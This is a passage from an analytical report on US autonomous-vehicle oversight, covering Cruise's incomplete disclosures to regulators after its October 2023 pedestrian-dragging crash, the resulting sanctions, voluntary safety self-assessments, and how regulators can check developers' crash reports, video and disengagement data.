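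Wood played the video from his home computer, where it kept freezing or going blank. At least two attendees recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. A Cruise lawyer at the meeting told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again. The team also marked the question about movement "[Not discussed]" in its notes. So Cruise knew that NHTSA had not seen the dragging. It did not explain in the meeting what the agency had missed, but it sent the full video less than three hours later.

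The afternoon meeting with the city went differently because the video played properly. Officials had Wood replay it as many as six times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said it was. One Cruise employee, who was also seeing the video for the first time, compared the car setting off again to a "jolt of lightning". The movement was therefore hard to miss in a clear picture.

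### What did the DMV see?

California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that the footage Cruise presented ended when the car first stopped. According to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again, and the DMV learned this from another government agency.

Several Cruise attendees said Wood had played the full video to the end at least once. Some recalled that officials were too shocked to keep watching. Others could not remember which version he had played, and one agreed with the DMV's account. A forensic check showed that Wood had the full file and shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but it did not show what he played.

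Both accounts may be honest, since a full video that froze at the first stop would have looked as if it ended there. Just after the meeting, Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues". On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording from six cameras. An official reportedly objected that this was not what the department had seen and asked for the nine-camera view, which suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full video. Quinn Emanuel likewise concluded that Cruise probably played the full video, or tried to, and that officials may well not have seen the dragging.

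Cruise agrees that it never told the DMV in words about the dragging, so the dispute matters less than it seems. Two attendees recalled Wood saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", but nobody could have learned from that phrase that a person was underneath. The head of government affairs had also emailed the DMV's director a summary at 8:28 am that left out the dragging. Some staff seem to have realised that the department had missed it, which would have given them a reason to phone the DMV that day. One person who had been at the meeting said afterwards that "we dodged a bullet", according to second-hand accounts in the review.

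### What did the CPUC hear?

The CPUC's account also conflicts with Cruise's. Kong (2023), the CPUC's lead analyst for automated vehicles, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that Jose Alvarado, a Cruise government affairs manager, told her by phone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. She also swore that he did not offer to show her a video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered and that she had declined.

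Internal messages from 10 and 24 October support Alvarado's account because they describe an offer before the CPUC had accused Cruise of anything. But they record only what Cruise staff believed, so they don't establish what Kong heard. Alvarado had attended the DMV meeting about an hour before the call. If Wood did play the full video there, Alvarado either failed to notice the movement or left it out when he spoke to Kong. If he failed to notice it, that would mean playing the video was not enough to make the movement clear even to Cruise's own staff.

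On 24 October, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". The CPUC had received the video five days earlier, in reply to a formal data request.

### The written reports

NHTSA requires a first report within a day of a serious crash involving an automated driving system, and an update on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 pm on 3 October without mentioning the dragging.

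The paralegal who wrote the draft said he did not know about the dragging. He sent it for approval to colleagues who did know, including the deputy general counsel and the lawyer who had noticed that the video cut out. The revisions changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line about damage to the car, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

While preparing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal then reported no updates, and no lawyer appears to have checked the filing. Quinn Emanuel dates the filing to 10 October, while NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates it to 11 October.

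Cruise did not describe the movement until 3 November, in an updated report that GM had urged it to file. One of Cruise's lawyers had argued that the report did not need to include the movement because a forthcoming recall notice would cover the same facts. Its lawyers had also reasoned that the reports were only meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened, which is hard to defend given the wording of the form.

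### How far can the Quinn Emanuel review be trusted?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. No senior person took charge of disclosure. Different staff attended different meetings, some without having seen the full video, and leaders disbanded the crisis team within a day.

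The review is open to objection because Cruise commissioned it. It was done for Cruise and GM, and Smith points out that it contains almost nothing about GM's discussions. The investigators also did not interview the regulators whose accounts they weighed against Cruise's. SFMTA argued that the CPUC should not settle the case solely on facts presented in reports that Cruise had paid for.

On the other hand, an outside investigator would have struggled to get the internal messages without Cruise's cooperation, and many of those in the review are damaging. A firm that wanted to protect its client at any cost would be unlikely to have published the "dodged a bullet" remark. The review is therefore most reliable on what staff knew and when, and weaker on intent, where more of the evidence came from the recollections of people who had reason to defend themselves.

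The review's main arguments for good faith are also weaker than they look. The review considers it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA while hiding it from the DMV, but NHTSA had asked for a copy that morning, whereas the DMV's written request came a week later. The review also counts the open discussion with city officials in Cruise's favour, and SFMTA specifically objected to that inference. By the review's own account, the employees who argued for showing the city the full video had not yet watched it and did not know that it showed the dragging.

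Most likely, many people at Cruise knew an awkward fact and were content to let someone else bring it up. These weaknesses do not prove that they conspired to hide it, and Cruise showed too little coordination that day to carry out a planned cover-up.

### The sanctions

| Sanction | Legal basis | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, 24 October 2023 | California Code of Regulations, title 13: § 228.20(b)(3) and (b)(6); § 227.42(b)(5) and (c) | No driverless testing or deployment, with no end date; testing with a safety operator still allowed |
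| CPUC penalty, June 2024 | California Public Utilities Code § 5378(b) | $112,500 and additional collision reports |
| NHTSA consent order, September 2024 | 49 U.S.C. § 30166 (duty to report) and § 30165(a)(3) (civil penalty) | $1.5 million, a corrective plan and regular safety reports for at least two years |
| Justice Department deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | Criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, in the wording of 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | $500,000, a compliance programme and three years of supervision |

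The suspension did by far the most damage. It resulted only partly from Cruise's conduct toward its regulators, though Quinn Emanuel calls it a "direct result" of that conduct. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds. One is that Cruise misrepresented safety information. Another, which the DMV applied to the missing disclosure, covers acts or omissions that create an unreasonable risk. The other two concern the danger of the vehicles themselves. The DMV could have suspended the permits on those two grounds even if Cruise had explained everything on 3 October, although being frank might have given Cruise a chance to negotiate.

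The CPUC did not have to prove intent. A company can violate Rule 1.1, which prohibits misleading the commission, by omitting essential facts, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. The judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full facts, a total of $112,500.

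The $112,500 fine, which news reports called the maximum, was the maximum only under § 5378(b). The ruling also cited § 2107, which allows up to $100,000 per offence, and 15 days at that rate would have been $1.5 million. Liedtke (2023) had reported that larger figure as the possible fine in *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise*. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

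According to the NHTSA order, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details about the ADS or the incident to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, but they suggest that the omissions in the October report were partly habitual.

The criminal case is the hardest to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes the intent "to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. The two are partly compatible. Quinn Emanuel asked whether the evidence established that employees meant to mislead regulators, whereas the charge concerned the company's written report and required only an intent to influence. A company may also accept a charge to avoid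 a trial. Still, after this admission, the review can't be treated as settling whether Cruise acted in good faith.

The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. SFist reported that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Vogt resigned in November 2023, less than a month after the suspension. By January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut its workforce by 24 per cent. Quinn Emanuel says Cruise removed senior leaders in the legal, regulatory and communications teams who had been involved in the disclosures, and prosecutors later counted the removal of responsible employees in the company's favour. The review criticises Vogt's leadership but does not establish why he resigned.

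In December 2023, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, still intended to fix Cruise, Liedtke reported. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and fold Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

GM did not cite the crash or Cruise's disclosures as a reason for its decision, but it is reasonable to infer that they contributed. Cruise never resumed its driverless service after October 2023, and a year without it made the business more expensive to rebuild and gave competitors time to grow. But robotaxis were already expensive before the crash, and GM might have made the same decision later even if Cruise had given every regulator a full account the morning after.

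## How well did published safety reports match company practice?

Uber ATG had not published a federal safety self-assessment when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Cruise published a safety report about eleven months before its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Later evidence directly contradicts very little of that report. Cruise mostly described its processes, and outsiders can rarely show that a company lacked a process it claimed to have. The larger problem was that readers could learn little from such a report about whether the processes worked.

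### The 2017 guidance and its twelve elements

The US format for these reports is the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), in which a developer tells the public how it approaches safety. NHTSA proposed a forerunner, the Safety Assessment Letter, in September 2016. According to the NTSB, NHTSA expected developers to submit the letter voluntarily but said it might make submission compulsory later. A year later, NHTSA replaced its 2016 policy with new guidance, *Automated Driving Systems*, which it called a "nonregulatory approach".

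The new guidance dropped three topics: privacy, registration and certification, and ethics. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the cuts, arguing that there was no agreed ethical framework for these vehicles and that the other two topics belonged to other authorities.

NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) that a company needs about 600 hours to write about the twelve remaining elements. This covers only the writing, since the engineering should already exist. The agency allots 90 hours each to fallback (how the car reaches a minimal risk condition), validation methods and data recording, and 85 to compliance with federal, state and local laws. It allots 45 hours each to object detection and response and to consumer education, and 30 to system safety. The last five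 elements get 25 hours each, or about three working days: the ODD, the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, and the behaviour of the ADS after a crash.

No federal rule requires a developer to publish a VSSA or to support its claims with any particular kind of evidence. NHTSA does not approve the reports or publish an evaluation of them. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* illustrates only the "types of summary information" companies may want to give. A developer could follow the guidance completely without publishing any test results.

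### What did the reports contain?

Published comparisons of VSSAs are few and informal. The trade magazine Traffic Technology Today compared the first three, from Waymo, Ford and GM, and found that the companies had very similar approaches. Each was testing a Level 4 vehicle confined to a mapped area of a city. Readers can learn about the companies' plans from this comparison, but little about the quality of their evidence.

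The NTSB considered the 16 safety reports available in 2019, when California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a safety operator. It found that the reports varied considerably in detail and topics covered, and blamed the voluntary system, the cursory guidance and the lack of any assessment. It did not rank the reports or score their individual elements.

Other readers were blunter. John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog called the first three reports "much more like slick marketing brochures" than evidence of what tests the vehicles had passed. After 24 companies had published reports, Gartner analyst Michael Ramsey told FreightWaves that some were fairly detailed but still resembled marketing documents more than engineering analysis. Although these are only impressions, they agree with the NTSB's view.

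In an early VSSA, Cruise's parent company, GM, wrote that its development and planned deployment of self-driving cars "fully addresses all 12 safety elements", one of which was post-crash behaviour. A company can address a subject and still get it wrong, so the later dragging incident does not make that statement false. To make the claim testable, GM would have had to specify what the car would do after hitting someone and how often it did so in tests.

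### What had Uber ATG published?

ATG had little to publish before the crash. It had no corporate safety plan or safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. ATG had also filed nothing with Arizona, which did not require an application or statement from companies that kept an operator in the car.

ATG could still have written a respectable-looking VSSA in early 2018, because many of its written rules were sensible. It banned phones, limited driving to 10 hours, required drug tests before and during employment, and gave operators at least three weeks of training. The NTSB's investigation found that practice differed considerably from those rules. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Tempe, had never taken a drug test for the company. ATG's disciplinary policy made using a phone while operating a vehicle grounds for dismissal,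 but ATG dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and retrained the other nine. ATG said managers checked in-car video at random, but it could not document how often.

Making the VSSA mandatory would not have exposed these gaps if ATG had only needed to list its policies. Someone would have had to ask for records, such as how many videos managers reviewed each month.

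ATG published its first VSSA on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash and seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads. According to the NTSB, it set out the company's safety plan. By the time testing resumed, ATG had made changes that investigators could examine. It had put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also created a safety department independent of the development teams and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. ATG gave the NTSB records of regular drug tests as well. These changes were a substantial improvement, but ATG made them after a death and during a federal investigation.

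ATG's SMS was much less advanced. In May 2019 ATG told the NTSB that full implementation would take four to five years, so for some time any public account of it would describe an unfinished system. The NTSB recommended that ATG complete the implementation. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had acquired ATG.

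The report has since become harder to find. NHTSA's index page, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists Uber among nine companies whose links the agency removed because they no longer worked. Safety reports are most useful when someone can compare them with what happened afterwards, so NHTSA should at least keep copies.

### The NTSB's recommendations and NHTSA's reply

In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental automated driving system on public roads (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA evaluate these assessments continuously and determine whether each testing plan had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of operators (H-19-48). The board argued that federal approval would give the public a minimum safeguard and help states that lacked the expertise to judge a testing plan.

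NHTSA (2020) declined, writing to the NTSB that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when understanding had improved, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable. But in April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations as "Open – Unacceptable Response" and described the existing reports as having very limited benefit.

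The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can usefully evaluate a safety plan before engineers agree on how to measure safe driving. The NTSB accepted that there was no standard measure of how well an ADS perceives the road, but replied that a reviewer could still judge the safeguards as a whole. This is persuasive for the failures in Tempe, because a reviewer doesn't need a perception metric to ask whether a company monitors its operators.

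Pennsylvania's experience supports the NTSB. Applicants for a state testing permit could submit either their VSSA or a risk mitigation plan, and two developers chose the VSSA. Officials asked all six applicants for more documents or clarification before granting any permit, so state reviewers could evidently find gaps without an agreed metric. But Pennsylvania was reviewing tests with a human in the car. NHTSA's objection is stronger for driverless service, where the evaluator has to judge how well the software drives.

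NHTSA's refusal was not due to a lack of legal power. In October 2018 an advocacy group, the Center for Auto Safety, petitioned the agency to make the assessments mandatory. Its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2018) pointed out that NHTSA's 2016 policy had recognised the agency's authority to require such reports. In December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) still included mandatory disclosure among its options.

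Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer NTSB recommendations but not to adopt them. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* notes that many refusals relate to cost, which federal agencies must weigh against benefits but the NTSB does not have to. Cost is a weak objection to requiring VSSAs in their present form. NHTSA estimates the labour at $70,596 per report and counts 32 active companies that have not published one, so the missing reports would cost about $2.3 million. It would cost more to have the federal government evaluate the reports seriously or to require companies to provide real evidence.

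When NHTSA sought to renew its approval to collect VSSAs, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy commented that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, objected that the format did not ask companies how they would share data that could validate or contradict their safety claims. NHTSA replied in February 2025 that revising the 2017 guidance was outside the scope of the renewal, and left the contents unchanged.

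### Cruise's 2022 report and the later evidence

Cruise released its safety report in November 2022, and Wessling (2022) summarised it in *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?*, an article for a robotics trade magazine. Cruise described a company-wide safety management system that employees could use to report safety concerns, and a review board of four outside experts. The company said it would start in lower-risk conditions and move to higher-risk ones as it met performance targets. It said it tested new software in simulation, on closed courses and on roads, where the car first had an operator in it and later did not.

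Soon after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the Intercept reported on internal assessments of risk to children. According to The Daily Beast's summary, *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the documents showed that Cruise kept its cars on the road despite knowing they had problems detecting children. In one test drive, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph. Cruise disputed that its cars failed to detect children or take appropriate care around them.

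The dummy test alone is limited evidence against Cruise, because companies run such tests to find failures before a child is involved. The software had recognised the dummy, which points to a failure after detection. The Intercept's account suggests that Cruise ran driverless cars near children before it had fixed the problem or shown that the remaining risk was acceptable, which would be more serious. To establish whether it did, an outsider would need to know the software version in each test, the date of any fix and Cruise's reasons for continuing to drive.

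Cruise confirmed more of the reporting on remote assistance. The New York Times had reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban environments. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) reported that he thought this was already low enough that reducing it further would bring little cost benefit. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, often because the car asked for help before it was certain to need it. Teslarati reported that Vogt also said the newspaper's figure counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before a person looked.

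Cruise's two figures together imply that the average help session lasted about half a minute to a minute, if its cars averaged 10 mph in city traffic. At that speed, a car takes about 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and two to four per cent of that time is 32 to 65 seconds. This supports Cruise's account of brief help and counts against the idea that people were steering the cars throughout. But a driverless service whose cars each need help about twice an hour depends on its data link and staffing, so a safety report should give the rate.

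Other developers have been no more open. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed help, and all seven refused to disclose it. Tesla, one of the seven, did say that its remote staff could take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

Cruise's claim of gradual expansion is harder to judge. NHTSA opened its investigation into hard braking and stranded cars on 12 December 2022, and four days later Cruise (2022) asked the CPUC for permission to expand its driverless service. By August 2023 San Francisco officials were reporting a wide range of driving problems. The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023) describes cars that blocked or failed to yield to emergency and transit vehicles. The city conceded that Cruise had driven too few driverless miles to compare crash rates meaningfully, but argued that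 such rates leave out much of what matters for safety.

The table classifies each gap as a contradiction, where the evidence conflicts with what Cruise claimed, or an omission, where the claim could be true but left out something a reader needed to know.

| Cruise's claim in 2022 | Later evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A company-wide SMS manages risk and checks that safeguards work | Internal documents on risk to children; poor leadership and coordination after the October 2023 crash | Possible contradiction. The documents suggest that the SMS tolerated a known risk, but Quinn Emanuel examined disclosure, not engineering |
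| The company moves to higher-risk conditions as it meets performance targets | A request to expand days after NHTSA opened an investigation; the city's complaints in 2023 | Possible contradiction, depending on what the targets covered |
| The fleet has driven 500,000 driverless miles without a major incident | NHTSA's investigation of hard braking and stranded cars within the stated ODD | Omission. A count of major incidents leaves out blocked fire engines and minor crashes |
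| The car responds to malfunctions on a five-level scale | The pullover that dragged the pedestrian; the recall of 950 systems | Omission. No level took account of a person beside or under the car |
| In driverless operation, the robotaxi drives itself | A remote assistance session every four to five miles | Omission. Cruise confirmed the rate a year later, after press reports |

None of these is a proven contradiction. Cruise's "complete stop" statement to reporters was easier to disprove because it concerned a single event on video. Quinn Emanuel, as quoted in Luu's notes, blamed the company's conduct partly on "a fundamental misapprehension" of its duty to be accountable and transparent. That finding is hard to reconcile with a report meant to show the public how Cruise handled safety, but it does not prove any particular statement in the report untrue.

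### Who still publishes, and is it worth doing?

NHTSA's index of Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments (VSSAs) now lists 26 companies. They include Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, May Mobility, Aurora and several truck developers, such as Kodiak, Waabi and Bot Auto, but not Tesla. Ten of the 26 were among the 16 companies named in June 2019 slides hosted by NIST. NHTSA counted four new VSSAs in 2024 and expects about four more each year. Its approval to collect them runs to April 2028.

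NHTSA still bases the suggested contents of a VSSA on the elements in its 2017 guidance. It wrote in 2025 that it did not know of any company that had updated its full VSSA, though two had added appendices on matters outside the guidance. The agency seems to have missed some revisions. Aurora (2022), which develops self-driving trucks, said that it routinely updated its safety report, and that year's edition covered its simulation tools and its system for managing faults. Sixteen reports were public by mid-2019, but NHTSA dates only two of those now available to 2018 or 2019. This suggests that some companies have replaced theirs.

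One argument for keeping the reports voluntary is speed, since NHTSA could start the scheme without writing a regulation. Companies can also explain their methods without revealing trade secrets, and can change the format as the technology changes. States use the reports when they consider permits and brief police and fire crews. In its report, Aurora called this openness invaluable for earning public trust and pledged not to launch its driverless truck until it had completed a safety case for the first operations, a specific commitment that outsiders can check.

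These are good reasons to let companies publish more than a regulator requires, but they do not explain why publication should be optional. After seven years, 27 of the 59 active developers NHTSA counted had published a VSSA or at least a web page. A company with poor test results can stay silent or describe only its processes. A short list of mandatory disclosures would reduce that problem and still let companies choose the format of the rest. The list could include the rate of remote assistance, the number of checks on safety operators, and the results of tests of how the car behaves after hitting someone.

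## How far can regulators check what developers tell them?

Mandatory disclosure helps only if someone can check whether the disclosures are true. In the United States, federal and state authorities split that job, and for most of the period covered here they depended on evidence the developers produced.

### Who regulates what

NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles and acts against defects, while the states regulate driving on public roads. The NTSB pointed out that this division fits automated vehicles badly, because the driver may be part of the vehicle. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, as it did with Cruise and Zoox.

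When Elaine Herzberg died, no federal standard covered automated driving. ATG's Volvo met every standard that applied to it, even after ATG switched off the factory emergency braking, because no standard required emergency braking. A federal inspector with full access to the car could therefore have found it compliant.

In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. Arizona was among the 29 that had some.

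### Arizona and California in 2018

Under a 2015 executive order, a company could test in Arizona without applying to the state, with or without anyone in the car, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor signed a second order. It required a company running empty vehicles to state in writing that the vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and were properly registered and insured. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the state transport department had no process for checking it.

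A company with an operator in the car did not have to file even that. An operator who watches the road is a safeguard, so the exemption made some sense, but Arizona never asked whether anyone made sure the operators were watching. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crashes and operator inattention, and have a group of experts evaluate it. By the time the board published its report, Arizona had changed nothing, and other developers could still test there as ATG had.

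California had required permits since 2014, and the DMV issued a separate kind for each stage of testing and deployment. To test with an operator, a company had to train its operators, test in controlled conditions beforehand, and report its crashes. DMV staff could ask for more documents before approving a permit. By January 2019 the DMV had approved only one permit for testing without an operator.

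This was much stricter than Arizona's approach, but it is not clear that it would have exposed ATG's weaknesses. Before the crash, ATG was also testing in San Francisco, where it needed a permit, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the permit led the company to review its operators' video more often. The NTSB cautioned that nobody had studied whether state permit schemes improved safety. Pennsylvania's guidance, which officials wrote with the Tempe crash in mind, addressed the problem more directly by requiring developers testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give a lone operator enhanced training.

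### What each kind of evidence can hide

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can hide | How an authority could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The developer's managers or lawyers | Any gap between written policy and practice | Ask for the records behind it, such as logs of checks on operators |
| Disengagement counts | The developer, from vehicle logs and operators' notes | Errors nobody noticed; takeovers the developer leaves out | Compare the count with a random sample of drive recordings |
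| Crash reports | The developer's staff, often before they have all the facts | Events after the first impact; near misses | Compare with police reports, emergency calls and the full vehicle log |
| Video | The vehicle's cameras, though the developer chooses the clip | Anything before, after or beside the clip | Obtain the original files from every camera |
| Safety case | The developer's engineers | Missing hazards; unfavourable test results | Have outside engineers pick claims and inspect the raw results |

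Video is the easiest evidence from developers to check, because a regulator that has the original file does not have to rely on anyone's description of it. Several regulators missed that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, partly because they watched the footage on a video call.

The longest argument has been about counts of disengagements, the switches from automated to manual driving that California required developers to report every year. The NTSB cited a 2019 critique by Koopman and Osyk, who warned that the count could reward the wrong behaviour. A developer could lower its number by leaving the software in control when it should disengage, while a cautious developer that disengaged early would look worse.

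California abandoned its count of test-driver takeovers in 2026. The California DMV agreed with the industry that the count mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with dangerous ones. Developers must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the automated driving system from driving reliably.

The new measure gives developers less reason to discourage cautious takeovers, but they have to decide what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, ATG's software reported no fault while it was predicting Herzberg's path incorrectly. If an attentive operator had braked for her, ATG could have argued that the system was working as designed and left the takeover out of its report. The DMV could reduce this problem by asking for recordings of a random sample of all takeovers, including those the developer considers routine.

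### The August 2023 decision

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the CPUC as well as the DMV before it can charge passengers. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already give such rides for free (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Refusing would have left the existing cars on the streets but given the companies less reason to add more.

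CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved Cruise's request after staff considered whether the company had followed the procedure and whether its Passenger Safety Plan was complete and reasonable. Such a plan covers matters like how riders find the right car, get out safely and reach someone for help. The CPUC had set no standard for how well the cars must drive. It left that to the DMV, which had approved Cruise's ODD, and so refused to limit the service's hours, area or fleet size.

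To support their complaints about blocked streets and emergency crews, San Francisco officials counted 92 unplanned stops reported through 911 calls in the last seven months of 2022, most of them involving Cruise. By August 2023 they had a year's log of almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars, and 55 written reports of interference from fire department staff. The CPUC called such incidents concerning but said that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change its findings. San Francisco (2023), in its application for a rehearing of the parallel Waymo decision, replied that the companies had no duty to report or even track these incidents. The city's log therefore depended on people happening to see a stopped car and complaining.

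The CPUC was right that such a log cannot be used to calculate an incident rate. But a log built on chance reports probably misses many incidents, so it is reasonable evidence of the minimum number, and the 55 fire department reports came from trained witnesses at work. Before the vote, the CPUC could have ordered Cruise to hand over its records of every unplanned stop. Instead, it approved the expansion before finishing the better reporting rules it had begun developing in May.

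The companies did volunteer some figures three days before the vote. Waymo told a meeting that it had to send staff to retrieve a car 58 times, and that this took 10 minutes on average. It did not say when it started timing. The companies had defined a "vehicle retrieval event" themselves, and the city noted that the definition seemed to leave out cars Waymo had moved without sending anyone. San Francisco's fire chief told the same meeting that some cars had interfered with emergency scenes for 30 minutes.

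The two sides also disagreed about injuries. City staff calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate was much higher than human drivers', based on four crashes in an estimated 790,000 miles. That is about five per million miles, but with only four crashes the true rate could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13. The CPUC rejected the comparison because of this uncertainty and because other road users had rear-ended the Cruise car in three of the four crashes. A safety operator was aboard in all three and had already taken over in one.

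These are good objections to the city's figure, but they apply equally to the CPUC's own finding that Cruise had "a good safety record", which rested partly on a count of five collisions under Cruise's driverless deployment permit. The CPUC also wrote that none of the reported incidents had caused bodily harm. Yet the appendix to its resolution describes a driverless crash in June 2022 after which people from both cars were treated for "allegedly minor injuries". The CPUC may have meant only crashes under the deployment permit, but it did not say so.

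Cruise's supporters also had reasonable arguments. Waiting for perfect data would have hurt people who cannot drive, and the CPUC kept the power to suspend or revoke the permission. It received 39 supportive responses to the request, many from disability groups and local businesses. But the CPUC treated the lack of systematic data as a reason to discount the city's complaints, even though its own rules were the reason nobody had collected the data.

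San Francisco challenged the CPUC's Waymo decision in court and lost in 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, the court would overturn the CPUC's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them. It held that the commission could focus on passengers and rely on the DMV for road safety, because the DMV knew far more about it. The ruling settles only what the CPUC was allowed to do, so it does not show that anyone had tested the evidence thoroughly. The judges were also not reviewing Cruise's permit.

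Stricter scrutiny of the city's complaints would probably not have prevented the dragging eight weeks later, because they were about cars that stopped when they should have moved. The Passenger Safety Plan dealt with the people inside the car. To find the fault, an official would have had to ask what the car did after hitting someone and then request the tests.

### Crash reports and the Standing General Order

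Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies in every state to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which a car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, companies had to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The 30-second window stops companies from leaving out a crash because the software handed over control just before impact.

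From June 2025, NHTSA gave companies five calendar days instead of one to report serious crashes under the order (Mayer Brown, 2025). The extra time could produce better reports, but haste was not the main problem with Cruise's first one, because people who knew about the dragging had approved it. The longer deadline also delays the agency's first look at a crash. Under the new rule, Cruise could have filed on 7 October 2023, the day after Forbes reported the dragging.

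The amendment also ended duplicate reporting. Previously, each company with a reporting duty had to file on the same crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The change saves paperwork and makes double counting less likely, but NHTSA loses a second account that might have contradicted the first.

Even honest reports need checking. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance systems as ADS, and vice versa, so a count of robotaxi crashes taken from the raw file can be wrong. NHTSA's crash reporting order also leaves out events without a crash, such as a car driving into a fire scene and forcing a crew to deal with it.

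A separate dispute, mainly about Tesla, is over how much of each report the public should see. Tesla asked NHTSA to treat its crash narratives as confidential business information, and the public file showed a redaction notice in place of the description. The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 to obtain withheld crash data. Tesla opposed the release, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed.

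That argument has some force for software version numbers, but much less for an account of which vehicle hit which on a public street. Cruise's narratives in the CPUC's appendix had only place names and a date blanked out, and they contained no obvious secrets. They also allowed the CPUC to answer the city's injury figures by showing that other road users had hit the Cruise cars from behind. Redaction can therefore hurt a developer with a good record. NHTSA can still read the full text and investigate, but redaction limits what researchers, cities and reporters can check.

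### California's revised rules

The rules California adopted in April 2026 address several of these gaps. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new reports on system failures, hard braking, vehicle immobilisations and miles travelled. The mileage makes it possible to calculate rates, which neither side could do properly in 2023. The immobilisation reports should produce much of the data San Francisco lacked. However, the definition of an immobilisation depends on manual intervention, so a car that blocks a fire engine and then drives off after a remote assistant advises it may still go uncounted.

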